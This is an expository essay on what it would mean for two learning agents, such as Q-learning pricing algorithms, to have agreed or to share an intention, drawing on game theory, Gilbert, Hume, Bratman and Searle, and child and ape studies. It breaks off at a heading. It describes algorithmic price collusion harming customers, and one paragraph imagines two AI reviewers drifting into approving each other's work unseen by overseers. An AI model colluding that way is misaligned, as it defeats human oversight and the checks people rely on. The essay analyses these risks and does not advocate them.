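# What it would mean for two learning agents to have reached an agreement

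## What is being asked when we ask whether two learning agents have agreed?

Many firms let software set their prices. On Amazon, algorithms already helped to set the prices of about a third of the top 1,600 products in 2015, according to an estimate cited in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025). This section concerns learning agents, which change how they act in response to the rewards or observations they receive. A pricing program that learns tries a price, observes the profit and shifts towards more profitable prices. When two competing sellers both use such programs, prices can settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody programmed them to do this and the programs exchanged no messages. The paper classes this as tacit collusion, the economists' term for rivals keeping prices up without communicating. It also cites evidence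 that in German localities with two competing petrol stations, margins rose 28% when both stations adopted pricing software. Margins did not rise when only one station adopted it, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

Did the two programs agree to keep prices high? The result is what a price-fixing deal would have produced, and both sellers gain from it at their customers' expense. But nobody can point to an event in which a deal was made. It is difficult to say what would have to be true of the programs, beyond the prices they post, for them to have agreed.

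### Agreeing to, agreeing that, and settling on a value

Two forecasters who both expect rain agree that it will rain, even if neither has heard of the other. Their opinions match, but they have no commitment to keep or break. When two neighbours agree to share a car to work, each can now count on the other, and each has a complaint if the other drives off alone.

Computer scientists use "agreement" in a more technical sense. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) considered processors that must settle on a single clock time or sensor reading although some of them are faulty and may send different values to different recipients. The processors agree, in this sense, if all the sound ones compute the same list of values, with one entry per processor, and the entry for each sound processor is the value it really holds. The entry for a faulty processor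 can be anything, provided it is the same in every sound processor's list. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that a procedure can guarantee agreement only if there are at least 3m + 1 processors, where m is the largest number of faulty ones, so tolerating one fault takes four processors.

Competition lawyers and philosophers want to know whether two programs have agreed *to do* something, in the neighbours' sense or one close to it. Matching outputs are not enough to show this, so two programs that both post a price of 1.80 have not necessarily agreed on that price. The programs may also agree *that* high prices are profitable without having agreed to charge them, since each may have reached that estimate without regard to what the other would do.

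### Policies, and what it means to freeze one

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it can distinguish. In much of the pricing research, it is a lookup table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents by Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of every action in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Each agent had 15 prices to choose from and observed only the two prices from the previous period, so it could distinguish 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and its finished policy is a list of 225 prices. Other policies are impossible to write out. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices. Each model's policy is the mapping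 from prompt to price that the network's weights and the sampling procedure produce.

While an agent is learning, its policy keeps changing. If it lowers its price after a rival undercuts it, it may be following a rule it already had or responding to an update it just made. To tell which, researchers switch learning off and examine the frozen policy. They call two agents that learned by interacting with each other a co-trained pair. Freezing loses something, because people keep thinking after they make an agreement and a frozen policy cannot. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso defend freezing by arguing that the policy used in the market is the one trained offline. That seems right for firms that deploy a finished program, but less so for firms whose programs keep learning from live sales.

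### The game

A small game makes the problem easier to see than a market with 225 situations. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. For the pricing case, read "cooperate" as keeping the price high and "defect" as undercutting. The payoffs used from here on are these, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
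|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given the other agent's policy. If the game is played once, defecting is always the best response, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An equilibrium is a set of policies that are each a best response to the others. The only equilibrium in the one-round game is mutual defection, which earns each agent 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. The payoffs also meet a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes as customary for repeated play, which is that steady cooperation earns each agent more per round (3) than taking turns to exploit each other (2.5 on average).

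A repeated game is the same game played round after round, so that an agent can make its choice depend on what happened earlier. Future payoffs usually count for less than present ones. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 does this: a payoff one round away counts δ times as much as one now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times, and so on. (One can equally read δ as the probability that there will be another round.)

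Repeating the game can make cooperation rational. Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) gives the general condition. If the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and defecting on a cooperator is worth 1, the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least 1 − δ. In this game, the rescaled reward is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.95, the value in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing game, cooperating is worth 60 and defecting is worth 24.

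Two agents are in equilibrium when neither could gain by changing its policy alone. This leaves open how they got there and whether either relies on the other, so being in a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough to show that they agreed. Two agents that defect in every round, whatever happens, are also in equilibrium at any δ, but few people would say they had agreed to ruin each other. There are also far too many equilibria for each to count as an agreement. The folk theorem shows that when the future matters enough, some equilibrium yields any given fraction of mutual cooperation, from none to all.

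### Why the record of play cannot settle it

If an agent remembers only the last round, there are four outcomes it can remember, so its policy is a list of four actions, one for each outcome. There are 2⁴ = 16 such policies, and half of them cooperate if both agents cooperated last time. Any two of those eight will cooperate forever if they start by cooperating. That makes 64 pairings, counting who plays which part, that produce the same record, in which both agents cooperate and get 3 each in every round.

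Four of the eight policies are well known: always-cooperate, grim trigger (described above), tit for tat and Pavlov. Tit for tat copies the other agent's last move. Pavlov cooperates if both agents made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. The table shows what happens when each policy plays a copy of itself and one agent is forced to defect once, after which both agents follow their policies again. The last column gives what the deviating agent earns from that round onwards at δ = 0.95; without the deviation it would have earned 60.

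| Policy of both agents | What follows one forced defection | Deviator's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperation resumes at once | 62.0 |
| Tit for tat | The two take turns defecting, for ever | 51.3 |
| Grim trigger | Both defect for ever | 24.0 |
| Pavlov | Both defect for one round, then cooperate | 60.1 |

Situations that arise in a pair's normal play are on-path, and those that arise only if someone departs from it are off-path. The four pairs behave identically on-path and differently off-path. A defector goes unpunished against always-cooperate but loses heavily against grim trigger. Pavlov visibly retaliates, but the defector still ends up slightly better off, because it gains 2 at once and loses 2 a round later, and the later loss counts for slightly less. An observer who saw the retaliation without adding up the gains and losses could easily mistake it for an effective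 deterrent.

Two agents can cooperate without following the same rule. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) has an example in which tit for tat plays grim trigger and both cooperate in every round. Tit for tat would respond to a defection by copying it, while grim trigger would never cooperate again. If an agreement includes some understanding of what happens when a party breaks it, these two have no agreement, but we can't tell that from their play as long as they keep cooperating.

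Longer records do not help, because another million rounds of cooperation would fit all 64 pairings as well as the first ten did. The problem is worse in richer games. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) mentions a two-firm pricing game with only three prices per firm that has 101 possible equilibria. With 15 prices, about 60% of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs settled on a single combination of prices, so their normal play uses only one of the 225 entries in each agent's table. The training logs do contain deviations, because learning agents experiment, but the logged responses came from policies that have since changed.

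The agents are no better able than the observer to tell which strategy is behind the behavior they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that tit for tat cannot distinguish between any two opponents that never defect first, because it never gives them occasion to behave differently. In the experiment described in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people tried to identify the strategies behind histories of play, and when several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. Observers therefore have some reason to doubt their first reading of a calm, high-priced market.

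### What each agent would have to know

When people agree, they normally all know that they have agreed, and know that the others know it too. This is usually called common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces it with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may believe that she alone knows. Once a student announces it, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students already knew about the instructor, so they learn only about each other's knowledge.

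Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and define common knowledge as the whole infinite series:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

They hold that common knowledge is inherent in various notions of agreement, and give the handshake that seals a deal as an everyday example. They are interested in computers, and they require little for a processor to know something. Its knowledge must depend only on its own history, and what it knows must be true. Under this definition, one can ask what two pricing programs know without first deciding whether they have minds.

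If both programs read the same public list of prices, and each has the information that the other reads it, the list works rather like the shared memory in one of Halpern and Moses's examples, where what everyone knows is automatically common knowledge. But the list contains only prices, not policies. Two programs might have common knowledge that both have charged 1.80 for a year, yet have no information about what either would do if the other charged 1.60.

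### Why the answer matters

Competition law in most places applies to agreements. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes current legal theory as focused on explicit agreements, so that tacit collusion with the same outcome is legal. The same price, with the same harm to customers, can therefore be illegal or legal depending on how it came about, and if no human intended to collude, it is unclear who would be held responsible. The right remedy also depends on how the price rose. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) lists, among other proposals, a ban on all communication channels between pricing algorithms, which would do little about prices that rose without communication.

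We are also asking whether the pattern will last. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave frozen agents new partners from other training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The original pairs' steady high prices gave no reason to expect this drop.

Anyone who relies on AI systems to check one another would face the same uncertainty. Suppose two systems review each other's work, both learn from the results, and both drift into approving whatever the other submits. An overseer would see a long run of approvals, but would see the same thing if all the work were good. An overseer who suspects the drift needs to know whether replacing one of the systems would end it, or whether the new system would learn the same habit from the one that stays.

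### Four kinds of criterion

Philosophers of collective action mostly look for states of mind. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarizes the main positions. John Searle holds that "we intend" cannot be reduced to what each of us intends, Michael Bratman builds shared agency out of individual plans that interlock, and Margaret Gilbert bases it on a joint commitment, which the parties create together and neither can cancel alone. A less demanding approach, with roots in game theory, is to examine whether each party keeps to the pattern because it expects the other to, and whether this is common knowledge. Experimenters force a deviation or change the partner, then observe what the policies do outside the usual course of play. Courts apply legal tests, which don't depend on settling the philosophical debate, since an entity can fall short of moral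 agency, as Fourie argues, and its actions can still have legal consequences.

Applying these criteria to the same pair can lead to opposite conclusions. Two managers who shake hands on a price and undercut each other the next morning have made an agreement by most philosophers' standards and any court's, but an experimenter who studied only their pricing would find no trace of it. Conversely, two copies of tit for tat will punish every defection, even though each can be written in a few lines of code.

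## What is an agreement between people, and how does one show without words?

People can agree without making promises. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gives the example of two men rowing a boat, who pull together by agreement though neither has promised the other anything. He thinks people came to leave one another's belongings alone in much the same way. Each of two neighbours sees that it would suit him to leave the other's goods alone, provided the other does the same. They show each other that they see this, both know it, and they act accordingly. Hume is willing to call this an agreement because each man holds back on the supposition that the other will too.

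Some of the pairs in the last section fail this standard straight away. If both agents always cooperate, neither one's choice depends on anything the other does. Tit for tat and grim trigger come closer, since each responds to the other's moves. Hume also thought that such an agreement can grow slowly, as people find out by experience what it costs to break it. That could almost describe two pricing programs learning that undercutting doesn't pay. But what people gain from the experience, in his account, is confidence about how others will behave, and their restraint rests on that expectation. A lookup table of 225 prices has no separate entry for what the rival will do next. (David Lewis later built a theory of convention on a similar idea.)

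The rowers' agreement also lacks the obligation that everyday agreements carry. Hume held that ideas of right and obligation arise only once a convention exists, so the convention cannot depend on them. If one rower stops, the other has wasted his effort, but nothing in Hume's description entitles him to complain, as a neighbour could if his car-sharing partner left without him.

### Why not an exchange of promises?

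The standard explanation of the complaint is that an agreement is an exchange of promises, so each party may complain if the other breaks their promise. Hume could not have accepted this as a general account, because he thought promises depend on conventions. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejected it because she thought promises produce the wrong pattern of obligations.

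In her example, Mike asks Jane what she would say to his walking Fido, the dog, at three and her feeding him at five. Jane says that's fine. Suppose they had literally exchanged promises instead. Mike would have been bound as soon as he spoke, while Jane was still free, whereas an agreement seems to bind both at the same moment. Now suppose that three o'clock comes and Mike stays in bed. He has broken his promise, but Jane's is intact and nobody has released her from it, so she must still feed the dog. Gilbert thinks this is wrong. When Mike breaks an agreement, it is broken for both of them, and it requires nothing more of Jane. (The dog muddies the example a little, since somebody ought to feed a hungry dog whatever Mike did. But Jane would then owe the meal to Fido, and not to Mike.)

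Adding conditions to the promises does not obviously help. Mike could promise to walk Fido on condition that Jane promises to feed him. Both might then become bound at once, but Jane would still have to feed Fido even if Mike failed to walk him. Or each could promise to act *if the other acts*. This frees Jane from that obligation, but it gives neither of them a reason to begin, and both could do nothing without breaking their word. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. Two copies of tit for tat that start by defecting will defect forever, even though each is following a rule that amounts to "I will if you will".

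Gilbert claims that the obligations of a typical agreement arise together, depend on each other and are unconditional, and that no exchange of promises has all three features. The philosopher Kent Bach replied in 1995 that her examples are exchanges only in a thin sense. Two people who each make a promise have not necessarily exchanged promises, just as two people who each give a present have not necessarily traded. Bach thought that promises exchanged in a fuller sense could amount to an agreement.

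*Agreement as Joint Promise* (Sheinman, 2011) develops a detailed version of the promise view. Each party promises unconditionally to do her part, but what moves her to promise is her belief that she will promise if and only if the other party does, and both parties are aware of this. This explains well why the two promises are made together. It seems to explain less well why one should lapse when the other is broken, because Jane's reason for promising in the morning does not cancel her promise when Mike lets her down in the afternoon. A defender could reply that Jane's obligation does survive, and that Mike has merely lost any right to complain if she ignores it. Intuitions about a single example are probably too weak to settle this.

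### A decision with two keys

Gilbert's own account starts with one person's decision. Suppose Molly decides to eat lunch in the factory cafeteria. The decision gives her a reason to go there, and if she went to a restaurant without changing her mind, something would have gone wrong. But she has no obligation to eat in the cafeteria, because she can get rid of the reason by changing her mind. Gilbert argues that obligations are reasons a person cannot create and destroy by her own will alone.

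An agreement, in her view, is a decision that two people make together. Mike and Jane have one when:

1. Mike intentionally expresses to Jane that he is willing to accept, jointly with her, that the walk is his job and the feeding is hers.
2. Jane expresses the same willingness to Mike.
3. It is common knowledge between them that both have done so.

These conditions create a joint commitment, which binds both parties or neither. Gilbert compares a personal decision to a lock with one key, which the decider holds. A joint commitment needs at least two keys, and each party has only one, so cancelling it takes the consent of both. Mike can still break the agreement by staying in bed, but breaking it is different from cancelling it, because it constrains him fully until he breaks it.

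Gilbert (2015) offers an explanation for the complaint in *Joint Commitment*, where she argues that parties to a joint commitment have the standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke them if they don't. A robber who says "give me your money" makes a demand in the ordinary sense but lacks this standing. The standing doesn't depend on the agreement being a good one. If Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him, then in Gilbert's view he really has agreed and has an obligation under the agreement, even if he has excellent reasons to break it. By the same reasoning, two managers who agree to fix prices would owe it to each other to do so, even though the law forbids it.

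Other philosophers have adopted the idea of a joint decision without accepting all of this. Gilbert later extended the idea to promises, which she came to see as joint commitments about what one party will do. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, object that a promise doesn't always need acceptance and that she misidentifies who makes it. If they are right, her account of promises fails, but her account of agreements could survive.

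Agents that exchange no words can, in one way, meet Gilbert's conditions for agreement more easily than those of the promise view. A nod is enough to express willingness, but it is hard to see how anyone could promise to keep a price at 1.80 merely by charging 1.80. However, her account excludes agreements that people drift into unawares. She finds it plausible that anyone who enters an agreement knows it, and she holds that the commitment exists only once every party has expressed willingness. Hume's agreements can take years to form. Two pricing programs that creep towards a high price over many thousands of rounds develop their behaviour in the gradual way Hume described, but it would be difficult to identify the round in which the second one accepted.

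*Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, by de Kenessey, distinguishes two ways of making a joint decision. In the familiar one, somebody makes a proposal and it takes effect if everyone accepts it. In the other, which de Kenessey calls propose-and-challenge, the proposal takes effect unless someone successfully objects. Silence signals acceptance in this second case because everyone stands ready to object to a proposal they think unjustified. A seller's price increase may resemble an unchallenged proposal when its rival doesn't undercut it, but a rival that is a Q-learning agent may leave its price alone without having considered any proposal, because it has not yet tried a lower price often enough to discover that it is more profitable.

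### Marks of a commitment

If Gilbert is right, joint commitments should show in what people do when something goes wrong. A party has standing to demand performance, so she can call back a partner who stops and rebuke one who refuses. Neither party can cancel alone, so one who wants to leave has reason to ask for release, or at least to give notice. Gilbert also says that each party is committed to promoting the success of the whole, as far as he can in conjunction with the others, which gives him reason to wait for a partner who has fallen behind and to help one who is struggling. Two people carrying a sofa up a staircase owe each other all this, unlike two strangers carrying their own boxes, and if one lets go of the sofa without a word, the other will object.

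Most of these marks do not require language, so psychologists have looked for them in young children and apes, who cannot explain what they think they have agreed to.

In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had an adult take part in four activities, some joint problem-solving tasks and some social games, with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees. At a fixed point in each activity, the adult stopped taking part, to test whether his partner would try to bring him back. Every child tried to do so at least once by communicating with him, but none of the chimpanzees did. Warneken and colleagues suggested that the children were perhaps trying to restore a shared goal. However, a child who enjoys a game and needs an adult to keep it going has reason to prod him even if they haven't agreed on anything.

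A better test keeps the game the same and varies only the commitment. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) describes two studies from 2009 in which Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues did this. Two- and three-year-olds played a game with an adult who unexpectedly stopped. Some children had first been explicitly invited to play together, and others were in a control condition. The three-year-olds tried to bring the adult back more often if they had been invited, but the two-year-olds showed no such difference. Presumably the children wanted the game to continue about equally in both conditions, so the difference among the three-year-olds is good evidence that the invitation itself mattered to them. The result also weakens the case that the children in the 2006 experiment were responding to a commitment, since none of them was older than two.

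In the second study, the researchers tempted three- and four-year-olds away from an activity they were doing with an adult. When the children had a joint commitment with the adult, both age groups were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing over a tool.

The signs of an agreement do not all appear together. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had three-year-olds either commit to assembling a puzzle with a puppet or work on their own puzzle while the puppet did another. The committed children were more likely to wait for the puppet, to help it without being asked and to take over its role when necessary. But the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they told on the puppet for cheating, or in whether they divided the rewards equally. An observer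 who looked only at tattling and sharing would have found no clear effect of the commitment.

In most of these experiments, an adult created the commitment by saying something. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2023) left out the verbal agreement. Three-year-olds repeatedly carried out an activity with a partner on whom they depended, and the researchers recorded how the children reacted when the partner stopped for different reasons. They chose this design because some evidence suggests that people infer a commitment from repeated joint activity and mutual dependence. A co-trained pair has plenty of both, but it may have no mechanism for inferring a commitment from them.

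### Bonobos that go back to grooming

The 2006 study tested only a few chimpanzees, and they were playing human games with a human. Later work has produced more favorable results for apes. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025) found that both chimpanzees and bonobos try to bring a passive partner back into a game, although infant bonobos communicated less than adults during the interruption.

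Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020), in *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, avoided human games altogether by interrupting bonobos that were already grooming each other. Sometimes a keeper called one animal by name and gave it food. At other times the keeper quickly opened and closed a sliding door, which suggested to the whole group that a meal was coming. The researchers interrupted 88 social activities in this way, and for comparison 26 solitary ones, in which a bonobo was grooming itself or playing alone. The average resumption rates were:

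| Interruption | Grooming a partner | Solitary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper calls one animal | 80% | 50% |
| Sliding door, whole group | 83% | 66% |

The bonobos went back to the same partner, usually within a minute or two, and 93% of the time to almost the same spot. They engaged with another partner first in only 1.5% of cases. Enjoying being groomed does not alone explain this well, because the groomer was more likely to restart the grooming than the one being groomed. But only 40% continued with the same part of the body, which was one of the researchers' criteria for resuming an old activity rather than starting a new one.

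Some of the more specific predictions failed. If a bonobo feels responsible for walking out on a partner, it should be more likely to signal before leaving, and more likely to return, when the keeper calls it alone than when the interruption is shared. Bonobos called alone were less likely to signal and no more likely to return. Other results did fit the idea that bonobos feel responsible. They signalled more before leaving a partner they were not close to or one who outranked them, much as people are more polite to strangers and superiors. Those responsible for the interruption were also more likely to communicate when resuming.

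Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, studied how apes begin and end activities when nobody interferes. They distinguish commitment as a *product*, the feeling of obligation, from commitment as a *process*, the exchange of signals by which partners reach it and later dissolve it. They recorded 1,242 bouts of play and grooming. Bonobos looked at each other and signalled before starting in 90% of cases, and chimpanzees in 69%. Some look or signal also came before parting in 92% of bonobo interactions and 86% of chimpanzee interactions, but these figures are less impressive than they seem, because a glance from just one animal was enough to count. Bonobos spent less time on these openings and closings with socially close partners, as human friends do, but chimpanzees did not.

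*Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2021) reports that bonobos and chimpanzees often resumed play or grooming after natural interruptions, with the same partner and in the same place. Friendship and rank did not affect whether they tried to resume, which makes politeness a less convincing explanation of resumption itself.

The main objection is that going back to a partner may show only that the activity was enjoyable. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* raises it against earlier observations of bonobos that resumed grooming after investigating a noise. The bonobos may have had a preference but no commitment, since partners usually reveal a commitment by sacrificing something to keep the collaboration going. The objection also applies to the 2020 experiment. Comparing social with solitary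 activities rules out a general urge to finish what one has started, but it cannot rule out that bonobos like grooming each other more than grooming themselves. An ape version of Gräfenhain's design, with the same activity and partner but no commitment, would be more informative, though it isn't obvious how to set it up.

Researchers still disagree about whether joint commitment is unique to humans. Tomasello (2025), who thinks it is, acknowledges the disagreement in *Shared Intentionality*. He asks why apes, if they do commit themselves jointly, have not developed tools and institutions like ours. That is a fair question about human culture, but a bonobo could have a modest sense of commitment to a grooming partner without being on the way to developing such institutions.

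### Which marks could a learned policy show?

Even a very simple agent can call a partner back. Two copies of tit for tat can fall into defecting by turns. With the payoffs from the last section and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent whose turn it is to defect will earn a discounted total of 51.3 if the alternation continues. If it cooperates once instead, both agents will cooperate from then on and it will earn 60. It gets 3 in that round instead of 5, so an observer would see it give something up to restore the collaboration. An agent that cares only about its own total would do the same, even though this looks like the sacrifice that is supposed to distinguish commitment from preference. A sacrifice is evidence of commitment only if the agent does not expect to get back what it gave up.

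Giving notice is harder to learn, because it normally lowers an agent's payoff. If an agent signalled that it was about to defect, its partner could defect as well, and the first agent would earn 1 in that round instead of 5. Learning would therefore tend to eliminate the signal. The result changes if partners punish announced defections less. Suppose an unannounced defection leads to permanent mutual defection, while an announced one leads to a single round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The agent then earns 24 if it defects without warning and 58 if it gives notice. It would still earn 60 by cooperating throughout, so it has no reason to defect, but an agent with an outside reason to defect for one round could well learn to announce it first.

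Neither behaviour would therefore show that the agents had agreed. A more informative test would follow the comparison Gräfenhain and colleagues made with children. Two groups of agents would have the same payoffs, but only one group would be able to exchange something that could serve as an invitation and an acceptance. The experimenter would then check whether the marks of agreement appeared only in that group. Even if they did, the agents might just have learned to associate the exchange with higher rewards.

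To show the remaining marks of agreement, an agent must be able to do more than set a price and remember the last round. If it can only change its price, it can't rebuke a rival without also costing it money, so an observer couldn't tell a rebuke from a punishment. Release is even harder to show. Suppose one seller released another from their arrangement two rounds ago, while a third seller's partner left without being released. If the last round's prices are the same in both cases, a policy that sees only those prices must respond identically. The agent would then act the same whether the agreement had been cancelled or broken, a distinction that is central to Gilbert's account.

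Learning creates a further difficulty because, while it is switched on, an agent revises its policy when its own rewards favour a change, without needing anyone else's consent. In Gilbert's terms, it can undo the policy alone. People also change their minds after agreeing, but they can recognize that they have broken the agreement. The learning agent's position is more like Molly's when she decides to skip the cafeteria.

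### Must the parties have the concept?

Gilbert also requires that the parties to a joint commitment have the concept of one, though they need not know the phrase or be able to analyse the concept. This might seem to rule out agreements between machines, since a lookup table of prices has no concepts.

A strict reading of this requirement also excludes some people. *The Sense of Commitment* (2016) points out that accounts like Gilbert's presuppose an understanding of common knowledge, which one should hesitate to ascribe to very young children. Yet by 18 months children can solve tasks that need two people at once, such as pulling at both ends of a tube to get the stickers inside, and there is evidence that very young children respond to commitments in some sense. It seems more reasonable to say that having the concept of an agreement comes in degrees than to say that these children have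 no real agreements and only behave as if they did. Having the concept consists largely in treating differently the cases it separates, such as a partner who asked to leave and one who just left, or a game two people agreed to play and one they happen to be playing side by side.

By that measure, three-year-olds have a good part of the concept, the evidence for bonobos is suggestive, and a policy that remembers only one round of prices has almost none of it. A policy with a longer memory and some means of signalling could in principle draw the same distinctions.

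Even if one drops the demand for concepts, a co-trained pair of Q-learning agents has no agreement in Gilbert's sense. Her third condition, common knowledge, can apply to programs under Halpern and Moses's definition, but her first two require each party to intentionally *express* willingness. A Q-learning agent does not try a high price in order to convey anything. Its rival can observe the price and learn from it, but the price is not an offer to the rival. The pair could still have an agreement in something like Hume's sense, if each agent keeps its price up because the other will do the same.

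## When do two agents share an intention?

People can intend something together without having agreed on it. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, gives the example of Isobel, who tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Neither has proposed anything to the other, yet either could truthfully say "we intend to go to London". Two agents trained together might therefore share an intention without having made an agreement.

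When Ben says "we're going shopping" about himself and Celia, he means more than that each of them intends to go. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what else he means.

We can compare the definitions using one pair of agents. Suppose two Q-learning agents have played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and have both learned grim trigger, remembering only the last round. They now experiment so rarely that they have cooperated for 10,000 rounds. Each policy is a best response to the other. Under some definitions, whether this pair shares an intention depends on whether the agents are still learning or their policies have been frozen.

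### Intentions that interlock

Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones. He thinks of an intention as part of a plan. As Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, explains, it settles what to do, rules out incompatible options and raises the question of how to carry it out. Gilbert restates Bratman's 1993 conditions, which for two people painting a house come to roughly this:

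1. I intend that we paint the house, and you intend that we paint the house.
2. Each of us intends that we do so in accordance with and because of both intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

Two people's plans mesh if they can carry out both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, one person plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple, so their plans don't mesh. Bratman requires each painter to *intend* that the plans mesh, because plans that fit by luck would not show much cooperation.

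A case in Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* shows why something like condition 2 is needed. Four neighbours around a courtyard are each preparing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise at six with their windows open, but not that the others know this too. Each decides to sing along at six so that all four will sing the anthem together. They succeed, but they do not sing it together intentionally, because each treats the others' singing much like a radio. This is uncomfortably close to what happens in a co-trained pair, where each agent has learned to use the other's regular behaviour.

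Condition 1 is problematic because, as the philosopher David Velleman pointed out, I can only intend what I think is mine to settle, and whether *we* paint the house is partly up to you. Bratman replied that I can intend that we paint if I can reasonably predict that you will do your share, just as I can intend to work on my tan this afternoon if I can reasonably predict sunshine. Velleman preferred conditional intentions, in which each person intends to act if the other does. Critics object, as with conditional promises, that two such intentions may leave both people doing nothing.

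Bratman's 2014 book *Shared Agency* adds more conditions. Each person must intend that they act through *mutual responsiveness*, adjusting their plans and actions to each other's to keep the joint activity on course. Each person's intention must persist only as long as the other's does. Both must believe that their intentions depend on each other in this way, and that they will succeed if the intentions last. For the activity itself to be shared, the responsiveness must actually help bring it about.

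Ludwig doubts that all of Bratman's conditions are necessary. He argues that people who form the interlocking intentions of conditions 1 and 2 and then carry them out have acted together intentionally, even if they thought success unlikely and could not tell whether the others had persisted. For example, saboteurs can carry out a joint mission under orders not to contact each other. Bratman can accept such cases because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient. A pair that does not meet them might still share an intention in some other way.

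The grim-trigger agents respond to each other, but not in the way Bratman has in mind. If one defects by mistake, the other defects forever, which ends the joint activity instead of repairing it. Two Pavlov agents come closer, since they return to cooperation after one bad round. The grim-trigger agents also have no plans that could mesh, because a policy that already gives an action for every situation leaves no details to work out. Asarnow argues that agents who cannot plan, such as small children, can still share agency in principle, so the agents' lack of plans may matter less than their failure to repair cooperation after a mistake.

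Testing a more capable pair would need a task with several routes to success. A researcher could block one agent's route and see whether the other changes its own route to fit, or goes to help. Common knowledge would need a separate test, in which the researcher varies what each agent can observe about the other's information and checks whether that agent's behaviour changes.

### The same careers, with and without a pact

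John Searle thought that no combination of ordinary individual intentions adds up to a shared intention. He asked us to imagine people in a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and a dance troupe that makes the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, so he looked for the difference in their minds.

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller offered a simple account of that difference in 1988. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, a member of a group has the intention needed for a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success are met, and believes that the members mutually believe this.

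In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle replied that a group can satisfy Tuomela and Miller's conditions without having a collective intention. He imagined a business-school class that has absorbed Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate believes that he will help humanity most by pursuing his own selfish interests, each intends to do so, and all of them know this about one another. In one version of the story, they simply go their separate ways. In the other, they first make a solemn pact to help humanity by each being selfish. Their careers could be identical in both versions, but Searle holds that only the graduates who made the pact have a collective intention.

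In both classes, the graduates know about one another's goals and beliefs, but only one class knows that there was a pact. Somebody who wants to explain shared intention in individual terms could say that this extra knowledge is what matters. The example may not refute Bratman's conditions either, because graduates who made no pact need not intend to help humanity *by way of* one another's intentions, and have no particular reason to adjust their careers to fit one another's.

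Searle concluded that "we intend" expresses a primitive attitude, which exists in individual minds but is different in kind from "I intend". A person can have it by mistake, for example if he is hallucinating the companion he thinks is pushing a car with him. To find this attitude in a trained system, a researcher would have to look for an internal state that represents the two agents as "we" and drives the choice of action. A table with four entries is too small to contain such a state. A neural network might contain one, but Searle offers little guidance on how to recognize it.

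Tuomela and Miller's conditions are easier to apply. On a generous reading, each grim-trigger agent intends to do its part, and its high estimate of the payoff from cooperating counts as a belief that conditions are right. But neither agent has any information about the other's estimates, so there is no sign of the required mutual belief. The definition also depends on what counts as a "part". If my part in our walk is only to keep a certain pace, I can do it while trying to trip you. Defining my part as contributing to a *shared* walk would avoid this problem but make the definition circular.

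### Gilbert's three criteria

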